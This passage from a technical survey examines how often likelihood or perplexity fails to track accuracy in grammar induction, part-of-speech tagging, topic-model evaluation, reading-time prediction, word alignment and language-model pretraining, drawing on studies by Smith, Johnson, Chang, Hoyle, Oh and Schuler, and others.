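After 75 passes, the grammar trained on tags alone fitted the text slightly better, yet almost two-thirds of its phrases crossed a gold bracket. Its cross-entropy had fallen during training, but its bracketing accuracy, the share of predicted phrases that cross no gold bracket, had not improved overall. This measure is more lenient than F1.

The errors came from regularities in the text. Nouns often come just before a full stop, so the grammar grouped the two into phrases, such as "Francisco" and the full stop in "Tell me about the public transportation from SFO to San Francisco." Pronouns often come just before verbs, so Pereira and Schabes expected a grammar learned from raw text to group those too.

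In one experiment in the same paper, poor search was the main problem. The training text was 100 palindromes made of the letters *a* and *b*. Without brackets, cross-entropy fell only from 1.57 to 1.44 in 40 passes, and the algorithm found no useful grammar. With brackets, it fell to 0.88 in 21 passes, and the resulting grammar was close to the best possible one. The better grammar had the higher likelihood, but training without brackets did not find it. In the air-travel experiment, by contrast, the inaccurate grammar had the slightly higher likelihood, so a better search for the maximum would not have chosen the accurate one.

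### Ten runs of one tagger

The relationship between likelihood and accuracy can change during a single training run. Johnson trained a 50-state HMM tagger from ten random starts for 1,000 passes each, and each run took about two and a half days. Accuracy often dropped after the first few passes, recovered after about 100, and then improved fairly steadily, while likelihood rose throughout. Someone who stopped after 20 passes could therefore have concluded that likelihood and accuracy conflict, even though both improved between passes 100 and 1,000.

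The ten runs finished with 1-to-1 accuracies between 0.38 and 0.45. That spread is as large as the difference between the average scores of EM and variational Bayes, the best alternative Johnson tested.

Variational Bayes estimates a distribution over parameters instead of a single best setting. It starts from a prior, in this case a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is small, the prior is sparse, meaning that it favours a few large probabilities and many near zero. In practice, only the M-step changes. Where EM divides one expected count by another, variational Bayes computes

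$$\tilde\theta_{y' \mid y} = \frac{f\big(\mathbb{E}[n_{y',y}] + \alpha\big)}{f\big(\mathbb{E}[n_y] + s\alpha\big)}, \qquad f(v) = e^{\psi(v)}$$

Here $n_{y',y}$ is the number of times state $y'$ follows state $y$, $n_y$ is the number of times $y$ occurs, $s$ is the number of states and $\psi$ is the digamma function. For large counts, $f(v)$ is about $v - \tfrac12$, but small counts shrink by a much larger proportion. With $\alpha = 0.1$, an expected count of 10 becomes 9.6, a count of 1 becomes 0.65, and a count of 0.1 becomes 0.005. Rare transitions therefore lose probability with each pass, and the model assigns the words to fewer states.

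| Training method | 1-to-1 accuracy | Many-to-1 accuracy | Variation of information (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM, 50 states | 0.40 | 0.62 | 4.46 |
| EM, 25 states | 0.46 | 0.56 | 4.23 |
| EM, 10 states | 0.41 | 0.43 | 4.32 |
| Variational Bayes, 50 states, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.47 | 0.50 | 4.28 |
| Variational Bayes, 50 states, $\alpha = 0.0001$ for words | 0.42 | 0.60 | 4.63 |

EM with 50 states has the best many-to-1 accuracy and the worst 1-to-1 accuracy. This is because EM gives each state a roughly equal share of the words, while six of the gold tags cover more than 55% of the text. EM must therefore split the common tags among several states.

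Suppose a text has 60 nouns, 25 verbs and 15 adverbs. One model splits the nouns evenly between two states and gives the verbs and the adverbs a state each. Its many-to-1 accuracy is 100%, but its 1-to-1 accuracy is only 70%, because only one of the two noun states can be matched to the noun tag. Another model puts all the nouns in one state and the verbs and adverbs together in a second. It scores 85% on both measures, so the two measures rank the models in opposite orders. Variation of information adds the uncertainty about the tag given the state to the uncertainty about the state given the tag, so it doesn't require matching states to tags. Variational Bayes with $\alpha = 0.1$ also does better than EM with 50 states on this measure.

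Maximising likelihood spreads the words evenly across states, probably because information from earlier words can help an HMM predict the next word only through the current state. Context can therefore lower the log-perplexity by at most the entropy of the state, which is highest when all the states are equally common. With fifty states, this limit is 5.6 bits per word if they are equally common and lower if they are not.

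The runs with fewer states show the conflict between likelihood and accuracy most directly. A 50-state HMM can represent any 25-state HMM, so its maximum likelihood is at least as high. Yet cutting from 50 states to 25 raised 1-to-1 accuracy from 0.40 to 0.46, about as much as the prior did. But many-to-1 accuracy fell, so whether likelihood and accuracy diverge here depends on how the evaluator matches states to tags.

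The kind of sparsity also matters. With $\alpha = 0.0001$ for the word probabilities, the prior strongly favours states that generate few different words, but the results were close to those of EM. Results also depended on the inference method. Gibbs sampling, which draws tag sequences at random from the posterior, scored only 0.37 and 0.51 with both $\alpha$ values at 0.1. Its likelihood was still rising after 50,000 passes, so the sampler had probably not converged.

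### Whether the runs with higher likelihood parse better

In *Novel Estimation Methods for Unsupervised Discovery of Latent Structure in Natural Language*, Smith (2006) trained the DMV from 100 random starts on English sequences of up to ten tags. After EM, the runs had similar likelihoods but very different accuracies. Likelihood had a correlation of 0.40 with directed accuracy, the share of words attached to the right head, and 0.23 with undirected accuracy, which ignores which of two linked words is the head.

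Choosing a run by its accuracy on labelled development sentences produced a parser with 63.4% directed accuracy, compared with roughly 42% for EM from a starting point like Klein and Manning's. Choosing by the likelihood of the development sentences did much worse, and adding more runs did not steadily improve the choice.

Smith also started EM from a model that treated all trees for a sentence as equally likely. Training improved cross-entropy from 30.60 to 26.07 bits per sentence, but directed accuracy fell from 31.0% to 22.7%. Undirected accuracy rose from 55.4% to 58.8%, so the parser linked more of the right pairs of words but got the direction wrong more often. Hsu and colleagues' two-word sentences are an extreme case of this problem.

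Smith concluded that likelihood does not predict accuracy well. *Depth-bounding is effective* reports a similar correlation of 0.39 ($p = 0.007$) across 60 PCFG runs but is more favourable, concluding that likelihood is noisy and unreliable yet good enough for a preliminary selection of runs. It also cites two other studies of grammar learning that found weak or no correlation.

The two conclusions are compatible. A correlation of 0.4 means a linear relationship with likelihood accounts for about 16% of the variance in accuracy. The low $p$-value is evidence that the correlation isn't zero, not that it is strong. The approximate 95% confidence intervals are 0.22 to 0.55 for Smith's 100 runs and 0.15 to 0.59 for the 60 PCFG runs.

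If likelihood and accuracy were normally distributed across runs with a correlation of 0.4, the highest-likelihood run out of 100 would on average be one standard deviation more accurate than the mean, while the most accurate run would be 2.5 standard deviations above it. Selecting runs by likelihood would therefore help to avoid bad ones but would rarely identify the best one.

*Depth-bounding is effective* uses likelihood to choose which training runs to combine. In its final experiments, the researchers ran the learner five times per language, kept the three runs with the highest likelihood, and combined their trees by choosing the splits with the most support. On development data, combining ten high-likelihood runs gave an F1 of 65.4, while the best single run, which they could identify only with gold trees, scored 63.4. Leaving that run out of the combination lowered the score by only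 0.1, so they did not need to know which run was best.

Of the 60 PCFG runs, 20 limited phrase nesting to two levels, 20 limited it to three, and 20 had no limit. The runs limited to two levels were significantly more accurate than those with no limit, so some of the correlation could reflect differences between the three groups.

### Contrastive estimation

If likelihood rewards the wrong regularities, one remedy is to change what the model must explain. Smith and Jason Eisner introduced contrastive estimation for this purpose in 2005, and Smith developed it further. For each training sentence $x$, the researcher defines a neighbourhood $N(x)$, a set containing $x$ and altered versions of it. Training then maximises the probability of the real sentence relative to the whole set:

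$$\sum_x \log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{\sum_{x' \in N(x)} p_\theta(x')}$$

Suppose each alteration deletes one word or swaps two adjacent words. The neighbourhood of "Mary met the senator" then has eight members, including "Mary the met senator", "Mary met senator the" and "Mary met the". To score well, the model must account for both the order of the words and the presence of each one.

The relation to likelihood is exact. Let $p_\theta(N(x))$ be the total probability of the neighbourhood. Then

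$$\log p_\theta(x) = \log p_\theta(N(x)) + \log p_\theta(x \mid N(x))$$

Contrastive estimation keeps only the last term, so it does not reward the model for predicting what all the neighbours have in common, which here is mostly the choice of words. If the neighbourhood contains every possible sentence, the first term is zero and the method is ordinary maximum likelihood.

Smith trained the DMV with eight neighbourhoods and compared the results with EM's. For each neighbourhood, Smith used labelled development data to choose among starting points and smoothing settings. In the table below, the log-likelihoods come from development sentences and the accuracies from test sentences.

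| The neighbourhood contains | Log-likelihood | Directed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences (maximum likelihood by EM, lightly smoothed) | −23.76 | 41.6% |
| All sequences of the same length | −24.06 | 45.5% |
| Up to two swaps | −24.48 | 40.2% |
| Any number of swaps that do not overlap | −24.53 | 47.6% |
| One deletion or up to two swaps | −24.70 | 51.2% |
| One swap | −24.75 | 41.2% |
| One deletion or one swap | −25.38 | 57.6% |
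| One deletion | −28.83 | 39.7% |
| Deletion of one run of adjacent words | −31.35 | 26.6% |

As expected, EM produced the highest likelihood. The most accurate model was 16 points more accurate than EM's, but its log-likelihood was at least 1.6 lower. Contrastive estimation therefore did not succeed by finding a higher likelihood maximum that EM had missed. When Smith used the successful contrastive models as starting points for EM, accuracy fell slightly. This is the same pattern as in the labelled-start experiments, but here the starting parameters were not estimated from labelled data, although labels had helped to select the models.

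The neighbourhood has to suit the task. Training with a neighbourhood of deletions alone was less accurate than EM, perhaps because many deletions leave a grammatical sentence. Removing "old" from "the old senator", for instance, leaves a grammatical phrase, but the objective still pushes the resulting sentence's probability down.

The contrastive objective was not a reliable guide to accuracy either. For the neighbourhood of one deletion or one swap, the accuracy of unsmoothed models ranged from 35.8% to 57.6% depending on the starting point. Choosing among these models by the contrastive objective gave 47.3%, better than EM but ten points worse than choosing with labels. Contrastive estimation also raised the accuracy of tagging with a dictionary from 78.0% to 88.7%.

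### Scoring trees by the phrases that survive paraphrase

*Improving Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Maximizing Semantic Information* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) uses evidence from outside the training text. Its method is based on the idea that phrases carry units of meaning, so a phrase is more likely than an arbitrary string of words to stay intact when someone rewords the sentence. The researchers have a language model, GPT-4o mini, paraphrase each sentence, and they record which strings of words reappear.

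A string that reappears only as part of a longer one doesn't count. If "Mary met the senator yesterday" becomes "Yesterday the senator was met by Mary", the string "the senator" counts but "senator" alone does not, and "met the" does not reappear at all. The researchers call the strings that count maximal substrings. They give each one a weight and define the semantic information, or SemInfo, of a tree $t$ as proportional to the sum over its phrases $s$:

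$$\sum_{s \in t} F(s) \, \log \frac{|\mathcal{D}|}{\big|\{x' \in \mathcal{D} : s \text{ is a maximal substring shared by } x \text{ and } x'\}\big|}$$

$F(s)$ measures how often the paraphrases keep the phrase, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the corpus. The logarithm gives less weight to strings that many sentences share, such as "of the", because they are weak evidence of what a particular sentence means. Search engines have long weighted keywords in a similar way.

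To compare SemInfo with likelihood, Chen and colleagues trained a neural PCFG with eight different random seeds. For each English validation sentence, they ranked the eight models by likelihood, by the SemInfo of the predicted tree, and by the F1 of that tree. They repeated this for five kinds of PCFG. The average rank correlation with F1 was between 0.63 and 0.93 for SemInfo but between −0.01 and 0.11 for log-likelihood, so likelihood was almost no help in predicting which model parsed a sentence best.

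Likelihood did better when Chen and colleagues averaged each score over the whole corpus and compared checkpoints from different stages of training. It correlated strongly with F1 early in training, but the correlation fell below 0.4 late in training, while SemInfo's stayed high. Likelihood can therefore distinguish a reasonable grammar from a very poor one but is much less useful for choosing among reasonable ones. Researchers still use it for similar choices. For example, *Probability Distribution Collapse* (2025), another study of neural grammar learning, uses validation likelihood to decide when to stop training early.

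Chen and colleagues then trained grammars to produce trees with high SemInfo. This raised F1 by an average of 7.85 points over training on likelihood alone, across five kinds of PCFG and four languages. The average gain was 13.1 points in English, 7.3 in French, 6.0 in Chinese and 4.9 in German. The gain was statistically significant in 17 of the 20 combinations of PCFG and language, with three runs per objective in each. The training objective still included the log-likelihood, which made training much more stable.

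The two objectives did not have the same information, because the paraphrases draw on what GPT-4o mini learned in its own training. But GPT-4o mini was not simply supplying the parses, since its F1 was only 36.2 when asked to bracket English sentences directly. Choosing the tree with the highest SemInfo, without a grammar, scored 58.3, and the trained grammars scored between 64.5 and 67.3. The grammars apparently reduced the effect of noise in the paraphrases, except in German, where choosing trees directly worked slightly better.

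### Learning grammar in stages from speech to children

In *A computational operationalisation of competing maturational theories of syntactic development* (May 2026), Marcheva-Nash, Salhan and Sun report both likelihood and F1 for a different kind of change in training. They took the rules of a PCFG from gold parses of adults' speech to children, then used variational Bayes to learn the rule probabilities from 126,152 of the sentences without their parses. Because the rules came from gold trees, the F1 scores are much higher than those of systems that learn from scratch.

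The researchers compared three orders in which a child might gain access to grammatical categories. In the "growing" order, simple noun and verb phrases come first and clause-level structure later. In the "inward" order, interjections and other conversational material come first, and much of the verb-phrase structure comes last. In the "continuity" condition, every rule is available from the start. When new rules became available, the learner used what it had already learned as a prior.

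| Order | F1 on speech to children | Log-likelihood per token on children's speech | Distance from gold rule probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing, most accurate setting | 0.8121 | −6.0545 | 0.256 |
| Inward, same setting | 0.7935 | −6.0941 | 0.274 |
| Continuity | 0.8000 | −6.0285 | 0.193 |

The growing order has higher likelihood and F1 than the inward order, and the two measures give the same ranking for most of the 72 matched pairs of settings. The growing order also has a slightly higher F1 than continuity, but continuity has the higher likelihood and rule probabilities closer to those counted from the gold parses.

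The differences are small, and the table shows the growing setting with the highest F1, which makes the growing order look better than it was on average. Its average F1 was 0.806, still above continuity. Also, F1 measures parses of what adults said, while likelihood measures how well the grammar predicts what children said. The grammar with probabilities counted directly from gold parses had a lower likelihood on the children's speech (−6.1823) than all three grammars in the table. That fits the labelled-start experiments, in which EM also raised likelihood by moving away from the gold counts.

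### Narrow ranges, few seeds and mixed families

A weak correlation among finished runs can partly reflect how similar their likelihoods are. Suppose accuracy depends on likelihood through a straight line with slope $b$, plus unrelated noise. Then

$$r^2 = \frac{b^2 \sigma_L^2}{b^2 \sigma_L^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\sigma_L$ is the spread of the likelihoods and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ is the spread of the noise. If $r$ is 0.8 in a varied set of models, it falls to 0.32 in a set with a quarter of the spread in likelihood, although the underlying relationship is the same. Since EM pushes every run towards a high likelihood, some of this probably happened in Smith's experiment. It can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation was only 0.12 among the 100 random models before training. In Chen and colleagues' late checkpoints, SemInfo could still rank the grammars by F1, so there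 were real differences in accuracy that likelihood failed to detect.

The small number of runs is another limit. With eight models, a rank correlation for one sentence must exceed about 0.7 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. Averaging over many sentences removes most of that noise, but every data point still comes from the same eight models, and another eight might behave differently. *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (2026) shows how much seeds can matter. It describes four pools of 24 models that were identical except for their seeds. The validity of their parses on held-out data ranged from 0.01 to 1.00, with pool medians between 0.24 and 0.55. When results vary this much, three or even eight runs could be very unrepresentative.

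Finally, a correlation can change sign depending on which models are included. Across all nine rows of Smith's table, the correlation between log-likelihood and directed accuracy is 0.66. Without the two deletion-only models, which are poor on both measures, it is −0.69. Nine models are too few for either number to be precise, and Smith's likelihoods for the contrastive models are upper bounds. But the correlation also changed sign when Nigam and colleagues changed the model family of their document classifiers. A correlation measured within one family of models therefore can't be assumed to hold in another, or in a mixture of the two.

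## Tests against human judgement and practical use

Most of the accuracy scores discussed so far compare a model's output with human annotations prepared in advance. Researchers can also ask people to work with the output, or test whether it improves a larger system. Such tests matter most for topic models, which have no gold standard. These models describe each document as a mixture of topics, where a topic is a probability distribution over words. Their users mostly want topics that help them explore a collection, but for years researchers compared the models mainly by held-out likelihood.

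### Finding the intruder

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested whether people could make sense of the topics that models learn. In its word-intrusion task, a person sees six words in random order and picks the one that doesn't belong. Five are the most probable words of one topic. The sixth, the intruder, has low probability in that topic but high probability in another. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people pick "apple". In "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", nothing connects the words, so people guess.

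The score, called model precision, is the share of people who find the intruder. Guessing would give about 0.17. One topic from the *New York Times* had "taxis" among its top words, alongside "committee", "legislation" and "republican". Seven of the eight people who saw it picked "taxis" as the intruder, so its precision was at most 0.125.

The topic-intrusion task tests how the model assigns topics to documents. A person sees a document's title and first few sentences, along with four topics, each represented by its eight most probable words. Three are the document's most probable topics according to the model, and the intruder is a topic with a low probability. For the headline "Forget the Bootleg, Just Download the Movie Legally", the four might be computers, shopping, film and legislation, and the person should reject legislation. If $\hat\theta_j$ is the model's estimate of topic $j$'s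 share of the document, each answer scores

$$\log \hat\theta_{\text{intruder}} - \log \hat\theta_{\text{chosen}}$$

The topic log odds is the average of people's scores, and it is 0 if everyone finds the intruder. Someone who mistakes a topic with a share of 0.40 for the intruder, when the true intruder has a share of 0.01, scores −3.7.

Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) estimates each document's topic shares separately. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) draws the shares from a common prior under which topics are nearly independent. The correlated topic model allows for topics that tend to occur together. Eight paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk completed each set of ten tasks.

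The correlated topic model usually predicted held-out documents best. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, its log-likelihood per word was −7.387, against −7.427 for LDA and −7.436 for pLSI. But its topics scored worst on both human tasks. Adding topics raised the likelihood of all three models on both corpora, while model precision tended to fall. Topic log odds hardly changed for LDA and pLSI but fell for the correlated topic model.

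Each trend line in Chang and colleagues' plots passes through only three points, one for each number of topics, so the effect of higher likelihood can't be separated from the effect of having more and narrower topics. The word intrusion test may also underrate the correlated topic model, because an intruder from a closely related topic can seem to belong. The study is good evidence that a higher likelihood does not guarantee more interpretable topics, but weaker evidence that it makes them less interpretable.

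### The scores that replaced likelihood

After this result, developers turned to automatic coherence scores, which estimate how closely a topic's top words are related. The usual one is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), averaged over pairs of top words:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(w_i, w_j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(w_i, w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}}{-\log P(w_i, w_j)}$$

The probabilities come from counting how often words occur together in a short window of text, typically ten words. If two words each occur in 1% of windows and occur together in 0.5%, their NPMI is 0.74. If they occur independently, it is 0.

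Early studies found that NPMI agreed reasonably well with human judgements of coherence, and developers largely stopped collecting those judgements. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) surveyed forty papers on neural topic models that claimed better coherence than earlier models, and found that none had used human judgements of coherence.

Hoyle and colleagues then compared LDA with two neural models on Wikipedia and *New York Times* text. They had at least 15 people judge each topic, because they calculated that a panel of eight, the size Chang and colleagues used, is too small to detect typical differences between models reliably. One of the neural models, D-VAE, had clearly the highest NPMI, and LDA came second. People did better at finding intruders in D-VAE's topics but gave LDA's topics higher ratings.

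Across individual topics, NPMI had rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.48 with human scores when the counts came from the full training text or a large reference corpus. To measure how often such scores are misleading, Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two sets of 50 topics and treated them as the output of two models. In 31% to 48% of the cases where NPMI differed significantly between the sets, the human scores did not differ meaningfully. Even for the best alternative score, this proportion was about a fifth.

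One cause was that NPMI gives obscure topics higher scores. People knew most of the words in over 90% of cases for LDA but only about 70% for D-VAE. Someone who doesn't know "conning" or "amidships" can't tell that both belong with "turrets", although the words often occur together in articles about warships.

### Language models as raters

Language models can now do some of this judging. *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026) uses a language model to rate how closely each topic's top ten words are related and to look for intruder words. It cites earlier work in which such ratings matched people's judgements better than the usual automatic scores did.

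In *ProxAnn*, Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2025) gave raters a task closer to what users of topic models do. Each rater reads seven documents and 15 keywords from one topic, writes a category label, and then judges how well seven other documents fit it. The best language models' judgements were statistically indistinguishable from those of a single human annotator. In the human judgements, LDA (2003) did at least as well as two newer methods.

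Matching one annotator is a modest achievement when annotators disagree. On summaries of bills in the US Congress, people's agreement about which documents fitted a topic was only 0.31 to 0.37 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it was 0.80 for reference categories built from human labels. The comparison also covered only eight topics per model in each collection.

Using several language models as judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because if they share a bias, their agreement is not independent confirmation. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) found that models judging themes in text agreed with each other more than with people, and sometimes gave full marks where a person had noticed missing details.

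Human checks remain useful, especially on new kinds of data. *When Lexical Change Misleads* (2026) studied topics whose vocabulary changes over time and found that the link between traditional coherence and human judgement varied greatly between models and datasets, although it had only three annotators. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) reused the word intrusion task with human participants on a specialised corpus and added a task that tests whether people can tell topics apart.

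### Predicting how long people take to read

Researchers can test a model against reading times without asking anyone to judge its output. A word's surprisal is its negative log-probability given the preceding words, and people tend to read words with high surprisal more slowly. Average surprisal is log-perplexity, so researchers can compare how well a model predicts text with how well the same probabilities predict reading times.

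Among the smaller language models of the 2010s, those with lower perplexity usually predicted reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022) found the opposite in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, which tested 17 models from three families (GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT) with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. The reading times came from 181 people who read ten stories at their own pace and from the eye movements of ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials.

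For each model, Oh and Schuler predicted reading times from basic features such as word length, then measured how much adding the model's surprisal improved the prediction. In every model family and on both datasets, surprisal from the smallest model improved the prediction most, and surprisal from larger models improved it less. This trend was statistically significant in five of the six combinations of family and dataset. However, OPT models generally had both lower perplexity and a better fit to reading times than GPT-2 models of similar size, so lower perplexity went with a worse fit within families but not between all of them.

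Larger models predicted reading times worst on names, other nouns and adjectives. After "Elvis", a large model assigns "Presley" a probability of almost 1, so the word has very low surprisal, but readers tend to slow down at names. The largest and smallest models' surprisal for such words typically differed by more than 2 bits. Oh and Schuler attribute this to large models having memorised far more text than any person has read.

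Later work supports part of this explanation. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) found that most Transformer models predict human reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, and then get worse. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) rules out the possibility that the models had seen the test passages in training. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) extends the result to brain imaging.

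In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) propose a different cause. Readers usually spend less than a quarter of a second on a word before moving on, which may be too little time to use the whole preceding context. Their expectations may therefore depend mostly on how common a word is and which word came just before it. In data from 470 readers, these simple statistics predicted reading times better than statistics over three to five words. Language models also predicted reading times best at about the stage of training when their predictions most resembled such short-range statistics.

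The reversal does not occur in all reading material. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five Chinese models on the same text and tested them on three eye-tracking collections. The table shows how much the models' surprisal improved predictions of total reading time late in training. The numbers are comparable only within a row.

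| What people read | 14M parameters | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel (30 readers) | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports (98 readers) | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopaedia-style passages (39 readers) | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

The same models give opposite trends for the novel and the encyclopaedia-style passages. Genre may be the reason, but the study includes only one work of fiction, so we can't separate the effect of genre from that of the collection's other features. The results also limit Michaelov and Levy's explanation, because the largest model's resemblance to three-word statistics fell by the same amount from its peak on the novel and the news reports, but its fit to total reading time fell by 3% on the novel and 24% on the news.

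*Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) challenges the conclusion that large language models are poor models of human reading. Language models process text through a series of layers, and earlier studies used only the probabilities from the last one. Kuribayashi and colleagues also computed next-word probabilities from the internal layers of 21 models. In the larger models, these probabilities fitted human data at least as well as those of smaller models. Early layers tended to match fast responses such as eye movements, and later layers slower ones.

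This challenge does not remove the divergence between likelihood and fit, because a model's likelihood comes from its last layer. It does show that a poor fit at the last layer is weak evidence about what the rest of the model has learned. Larger models also tend to have more layers, which gives them an advantage if researchers compare models by their best layer.

### Better tags and better grammars

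Many taggers are built to supply tags to another system, so their output can be tested by how well that system performs. Headden, McClosky and Charniak (2008), in *Evaluating Unsupervised Part-of-Speech Tagging for Grammar Induction*, gave tags from several unsupervised taggers to the DMV, the constituent-context model (CCM) and a combination of the two, all of which learn grammar without gold trees. The CCM uses the tags inside and beside each string of tags to learn which strings form phrases.

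| Source of the tags | 1-to-1 accuracy | Many-to-1 accuracy | F1 of the CCM | Directed accuracy of the DMV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold standard | 1.00 | 1.00 | 71.5 | 45.4 |
| Word classes learned partly from spelling, 50 tags | 0.47 | 0.72 | 31.1 | 31.5 |
| HMM trained by EM, 50 tags | 0.36 | 0.58 | 56.6 | 39.3 |
| HMM trained by variational Bayes, 50 tags | 0.38 | 0.42 | 34.7 | 29.0 |
| Clusters of words with similar neighbours, 200 tags | 0.32 | 0.59 | 61.9 | 22.7 |

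The spelling-based tagger was the most accurate of the unsupervised taggers on both measures, but the CCM parsed about twice as well with the 200 clusters as with that tagger's tags. Headden and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Across four tagging scores and six grammar scores, tau ranged only from −0.25 to 0.29.

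In Johnson's experiments, HMMs trained with Variational Bayes had higher 1-to-1 accuracy than those trained with EM, and the same was true here, slightly, with 50 tags. Yet the EM-trained HMM's tags gave better grammars on all six measures, whether the taggers had 10, 20 or 50 tags. The tagger trained purely to maximise likelihood was therefore more useful than its 1-to-1 accuracy suggested.

When Headden and colleagues trained a supervised parser on gold trees whose tags they had replaced with induced ones, Kendall's tau between tagging accuracy and parsing F1 was 0.62 for the 1-to-1 measure and 0.83 for many-to-1. Tagging accuracy was thus a good guide to how useful the tags were for that parser, though it was a poor guide for the three grammar learners. Testing tags with only one downstream system can therefore be as misleading as relying on a single accuracy score.

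### Better alignments and better translations

Fraser and Marcu (2007), in *Measuring Word Alignment Quality for Statistical Machine Translation*, found a similar problem in translation. Statistical translation systems at the time learned from word alignments, which link the words of a sentence to their counterparts in its translation. Fraser and Marcu varied alignment quality by giving the aligner more or less text, built a translation system from each alignment, and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference translations.

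Alignment error rate, the standard score, explained only 16% of the variation in BLEU for French to English. Its formula is partly to blame. Annotators mark some links as sure and others as merely possible. With $A$ for the system's links, $S$ for the sure links and $P$ for all acceptable links, sure or possible,

$$1 - \mathrm{AER} = \frac{|P \cap A| + |S \cap A|}{|S| + |A|}$$

Precision is the share of the system's links that are in $P$, and recall is the share of sure links that the system found. Suppose there are 100 sure links and the system proposes 100 links. The error rate is 0.5 whether precision and recall are both 0.50 or precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.25. A system can thus score well by proposing only a few safe links and missing many others.

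Fraser and Marcu recommend an F-measure with an adjustable weight $\alpha$:

$$F_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha/\text{precision} + (1-\alpha)/\text{recall}}$$

Values of $\alpha$ below 0.5 give more weight to recall. With the best values of $\alpha$, the F-measure explained 80–85% of the variation in BLEU on the same French task, 93% on an Arabic task and 94% on a Romanian one, but only 62–64% on a larger French task. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each $\alpha$ to maximise the correlation. BLEU is only a proxy for how accurate and clear a reader would find a translation.

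Most of the earlier evidence that likelihood and accuracy diverge relies on gold-standard scores, which can diverge from usefulness. The results of Headden and colleagues and of Fraser and Marcu matter here for that reason, although neither study compared likelihood with usefulness.

### Are the errors really errors?

This raises again the objection that likelihood sometimes finds a reasonable analysis that the annotation scheme rejects, as with the DMV's determiners and EM's regrouping of inconsistently tagged nouns. The choice of scheme can greatly affect how closely measured accuracy tracks BLEU. When Fraser and Marcu re-annotated 110 French sentences under different guidelines, the share of variation in BLEU explained by a balanced F-measure rose from 20% to 67%, although the alignments being scored had not changed.

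Human raters can also reject reasonable output. In Hoyle and colleagues' 2021 study, one LDA topic included "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker". The topic describes the newspaper's property listings well, but only 23% of people found the intruder, a word inserted from outside the topic. In *Unsupervised Dependency Parsing without Gold Part-of-Speech Tags*, Spitkovsky, Alshawi and colleagues (2011) show that automatically learned word clusters can work better than hand-annotated gold tags for learning a dependency grammar.

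Headden and colleagues got their best results on five of the six grammar measures with gold tags. They conclude that the tags capture something real that grammar learners can use. The comparison probably favours gold tags, because the trees used to score the grammars come from the same treebank. But seven of the induced taggings beat the gold tags on the sixth measure, the bracketing F1 of the combined model.

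Some errors are also hard to defend under any scheme, such as one grammar's grouping of "Francisco" with the full stop. Unless critics name the alternative analysis and apply it consistently, they can excuse almost any mistake as a difference of convention. Klein and Manning applied an alternative analysis of determiners, but it removed less than a quarter of the DMV's apparent errors.

The reading-time results involve no gold tags or trees, so an annotation scheme cannot explain them either. In those experiments, models that predicted text better were worse at predicting some readers' behaviour. However, matching human reading times is a goal for psycholinguists, and few developers train language models to do this.

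## Language models: pretraining loss against benchmark results

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. The pretraining loss is the model's log-perplexity on text held back from that training. Developers then turn this base model into an assistant through post-training, which consists of fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning that rewards good answers. They judge the finished model largely by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems in subjects such as mathematics or programming.

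A benchmark question usually has a known answer and no hidden tree or tag sequence to recover, so loss and accuracy diverge for different reasons than in parsers and taggers. Pretraining loss is measured on the base model and averaged over all kinds of text, while a benchmark tests particular skills, often after post-training. Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that log-perplexity measures next-token prediction, not task success, but finds it striking how well it still correlates with how capable models seem in practice.

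### Models trained on the same data

Loss is most informative when the models being compared were trained on the same text. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025, cited in Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026, *Small-Scale Experiments*) showed that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same loss, even when they differ in size, architecture, training settings or tokeniser. Lourie and colleagues call this the perplexity-capability correspondence.

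To see why the data matter, divide the test text into kinds, such as web pages, code and mathematics. If kind $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the tokens, the overall loss is

$$L = \sum_k w_k L_k$$

Suppose the test text is 90% web pages and 10% mathematics. Model A has a loss of 2.00 on the web pages and 1.00 on the mathematics, or 1.900 overall. Model B, trained on a mixture with less mathematics, has losses of 1.95 and 1.40, or 1.895 overall. Model B has the lower overall loss but predicts mathematics much worse. For models trained on the same mixture, the loss is probably distributed across the kinds of text in much the same way, so the overall loss is enough to compare them.

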